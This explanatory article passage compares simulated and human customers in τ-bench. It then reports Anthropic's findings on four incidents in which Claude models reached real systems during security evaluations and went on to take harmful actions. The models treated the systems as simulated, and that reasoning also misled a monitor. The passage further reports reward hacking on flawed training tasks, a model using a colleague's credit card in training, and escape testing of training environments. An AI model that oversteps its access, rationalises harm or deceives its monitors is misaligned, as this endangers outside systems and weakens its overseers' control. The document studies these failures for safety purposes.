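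Developers can close this gap without risk to outsiders by adding requests in other languages to the sandbox. Liu and colleagues recommend the same approach for the other three parts. For instance, a sandbox could make some tool calls time out, or offer two similar tools at different prices. This is domain randomisation applied to software and, as in robotics, it is limited to variations the designers thought of.

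The four parts also overlap. A simulated customer writes much of what the agent observes, responds to the agent's actions, and in some sandboxes rates the result. If it imitates a person poorly, it can therefore distort observations, transitions and rewards at once.

### Simulated and human customers

Zhou and colleagues measured how poorly simulated customers imitate people. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks, with the same agent and written roles that the simulated customers receive. Three separate groups covered all the tasks, so the researchers could also see how much people differ. They compared the human customers with 31 language models.

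For each habit, such as expressing uncertainty, they compared its rate M among simulated customers with its rate H among people:

similarity = 100 · 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

If people expressed uncertainty in 20% of their messages, a simulated customer that did so in either 5% or 80% of its messages would have a similarity score of 40.

Zhou and colleagues averaged such scores into four measures of behaviour. A fifth measure compares how the customers rated the agent afterwards, and a sixth compares how often the agent succeeded with each kind of customer on tasks of similar difficulty. The overall score is the average of all six.

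| | Other people | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of writing | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 |
| Information given in each message | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 |
| Asking for clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 |
| Reaction to the agent's errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 |
| Overall | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest overall score of the 31 models. More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers, except within OpenAI's GPT series. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour scored only 46.9 to 67.2.

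The simulated customers were more cooperative than people, gave all their details at the start, and rarely seemed unsure what they wanted. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly instead of complaining. The agent succeeded more often with them than with people.

They also rated the agent too generously afterwards. GPT-5.1 overrated how human-like the agent seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18%. The automatic pass-or-fail result was almost unrelated to what people thought of the service. For example, checking for an exact match with the expected database doesn't measure whether the agent asked too many questions.

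The gap in success rates was smaller than the gap in behaviour. GPT-4o scored 90.4 on success rates, close to the 91.9 for other people, but only 31.5 on writing style. As with the robot simulators, a crude imitation may be good enough for some purposes. A developer can use a simulated customer that scores well on success rates to estimate how often the agent completes a task, but needs people to find out whether customers will come back.

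The study probably understates the difference between simulated and real customers, because its human participants were also playing a role, and someone paid to ask for a refund has not lost any money. Later audits also found errors in some of the tasks and their automatic scoring, although these affected human and simulated customers alike. An average over all participants can also hide differences between groups. Zhou and colleagues mention concurrent work by Seshadri and colleagues, which used τ-bench's retail tasks to study demographic disparities in simulated users.

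Zhou and colleagues tested agents but did not train them, so the effect on learning has to be inferred. An agent that practises with customers who state everything at once has little reason to learn to ask for missing details. If the reward comes from simulated ratings, the agent is also rewarded for service that would annoy a person.

### Four incidents on the real internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened during security evaluations that the same outside partner had built. Each prompt set a fictional exercise and included a statement that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

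Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training, and found no other case as serious. The four models described their situation in quite different ways:

| Model | How it described the systems it had reached |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated, despite repeated evidence that they were real |
| An internal research model | Part of a copy of the whole internet, until it realised they were real and stopped |
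| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise, though it never called them simulated |

At first, Anthropic largely took such statements at face value and saw the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had also been reckless and that some of their reasoning was biased towards carrying on. The evidence is most detailed for Mythos 5.

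Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own and asked whether the result came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only 1% as real. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not raised the question for the rest.

This comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies were asked the question directly, while the original model had to raise it unprompted. The copies also hadn't read the false statement that there was no internet access. But the experiment shows that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence.

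Anthropic also replayed the transcript up to various points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to a harmful plan, it acknowledged that they might in as many as 88% of replays. Within about 200 more actions, the figure dropped to about 15%, and later it stayed close to zero for a long stretch, even though the evidence that the internet was real kept growing.

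In a third experiment, Anthropic edited the transcript just before that commitment to make the internet look more obviously real. Mythos 5 then wrote that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from continuing by the same route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays.

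So the stated belief seems to have had little influence on what the model did, and looks more like an excuse than a reason. However, Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading. Other language models classified most of the answers, and Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the individual percentages.

### Did training in sandboxes cause it?

A natural explanation is that a model trained mostly in simulations learns to assume that everything is one. Anthropic itself raises this possibility.

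Suppose one in 1,000 of the settings an agent has encountered was real, and it now sees evidence that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. By Bayes' rule, it should put the chance that the current setting is real at about 9%. A second independent piece of evidence of the same strength raises this to 91%, and a third to 99.9%.

A history of simulations can therefore explain why an agent initially doubts that its environment is real, but not why it keeps doubting through hours of contrary evidence. Explaining that requires assuming that its sandboxes were so realistic that it no longer counts realistic details as evidence. The internal research model's theory of a complete copy of the internet is consistent with this assumption. But Mythos 5 could still recognise such details as evidence when it saw them one at a time.

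The explanation also does not cover all four cases. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, and the early version of Opus 4.6 never mentioned a simulation.

Anthropic searched its training records for a cause but found no single one. During Mythos 5's trial-and-error training, a classifier flagged mild forms of biased reasoning in 3.4% of early episodes and 2.0% of late ones. The rate stayed roughly flat or fell for the four other models Anthropic examined. If training had been rewarding such reasoning, the rate would probably have risen.

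Much more rarely, in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by reasoning that the setting was only simulated. Most of these episodes came from a group of computer-use tasks in which a flaw had made the intended solution unavailable. In one case, the model used a colleague's credit card without clear permission and reasoned that this was fine in a sandbox. On tasks of this kind, such behaviour fell from 0.65% of episodes to 0.14% over the course of training.

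These figures are evidence against the simple version of the explanation, in which more practice in sandboxes makes the problem worse. But a model could behave badly less often and still be just as inclined to assume that it is in a simulation. Anthropic counted episodes in which a model used the simulation as an excuse for bad behaviour, and did not measure how readily it assumed that it was in one. The assumption was true in these training tasks, so nothing would have corrected it. This would resemble the failure of the CoinRun agents, which could not learn that the coin and the end of the level were different things because the two always occurred together.

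### Flawed tasks

There is stronger evidence that flaws in the training tasks cause bad behaviour. Anthropic reported in August that tasks a model can cheat on, or can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to it. When Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own environments with such flaws, the model became willing to take potentially harmful actions to get a high score. In a later simulated security test, a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit such flaws attacked an outside company's systems in 38% of runs, while none of eight production models did so.

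Smaller habits can also carry over from one sandbox to another. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of a model's training because the model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, though some of its other tasks did have a reviewer. When Anthropic paused changes to its training environments for about a month that spring, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could exploit.

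Developers can also use sandboxes to teach restraint. Anthropic takes an ordinary task, makes it impossible for a legitimate reason, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, but now considers that decision a mistake.

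To measure the effect, Anthropic resumed training from a midway checkpoint with more of these tasks. It scored biased reasoning from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. The average was about 5.2 at the checkpoint, 4.1 for the final Mythos 5, and 2.8 for the version with the extra tasks. What a sandbox rewards therefore seems to matter at least as much as the sandboxing itself.

However, these scores come from simulated tests, which are a doubtful guide here. In simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, two newer models. In the runs where they did harm, the newer models always wrote, correctly, that the setting was fake. Such a test can't establish what a model would do in a setting it took to be real. Anthropic is trying to make its simulations more convincing, but that approach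 would fail with a model that treats realistic details as part of the simulation.

### Cutting off the internet

Anthropic began tightening its containment in August. Its security evaluations now run without internet access by default, and someone has to check the configuration before each one begins. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In October, it restricted internet access in internal evaluations after further cases of dangerous behaviour involving government websites, according to Twin Cities News Talk's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

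According to *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, OpenAI took the training of its most advanced models offline and had its strongest models attack the barriers. These models looked for ways to escape from isolated machines, reach the internet, and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be separate.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed on November 18 and set out separate safeguards for research, use by staff and public release. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a training job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, staff can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

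Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if the partner's environments had been isolated as intended. Monitoring alone is less dependable. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's claims about a simulation also misled the monitor. When Anthropic removed the reasoning from its input, the monitor flagged about half.

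The costs are a matter of inference. Offline training need not stop an agent from learning to write code, use tools or find its way around a website, since copies can teach all of these. Two other things are harder to copy:

- Live services change. An agent that practises on last year's copy of a shop's website will not see this year's checkout page, or the particular ways in which the real site fails under heavy traffic. Developers can refresh the copies and add faults, but they will miss some.
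- No training episode is real. In the Bayesian example, this lowers the share of real settings from one in 1,000 to none. Models also learn about the real internet from text, so the effect is unlikely to be that extreme, but their own practice would never contradict the assumption that they are in a simulation.

Both matter because these models eventually work for customers on live systems, like the server agent once its operators let it run during the day.

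Restoring live access would not by itself solve the second problem, though. If the reward depends only on completing the task, an agent that harms a real website along the way gets the same reward as one that doesn't. The agent would gain experience with real systems without learning to treat them more carefully.

A safer aim is an agent that behaves the same whether or not it thinks the setting is real. Such an agent could be wrong about the setting without doing harm. Anthropic's new rules for evaluations are a step in this direction. Under them, evaluators should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If the connection turns out to work, the instruction still applies, whereas the claim about access would be false and may suggest to the agent that the internet is fake.

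Experiments with the incident transcripts support this change. Opus 4.7 took some action against the real company's system in about 69% of replays, and adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the system that access was not permitted reduced the figure to 23%, and most of the remaining actions only read information. An explicit prohibition in the prompt reduced it to zero.

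But instructions become less effective as a run continues. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the systems named in its task, the model stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it had taken three more turns since. The runs in the four incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so a single instruction at the start may not be enough.
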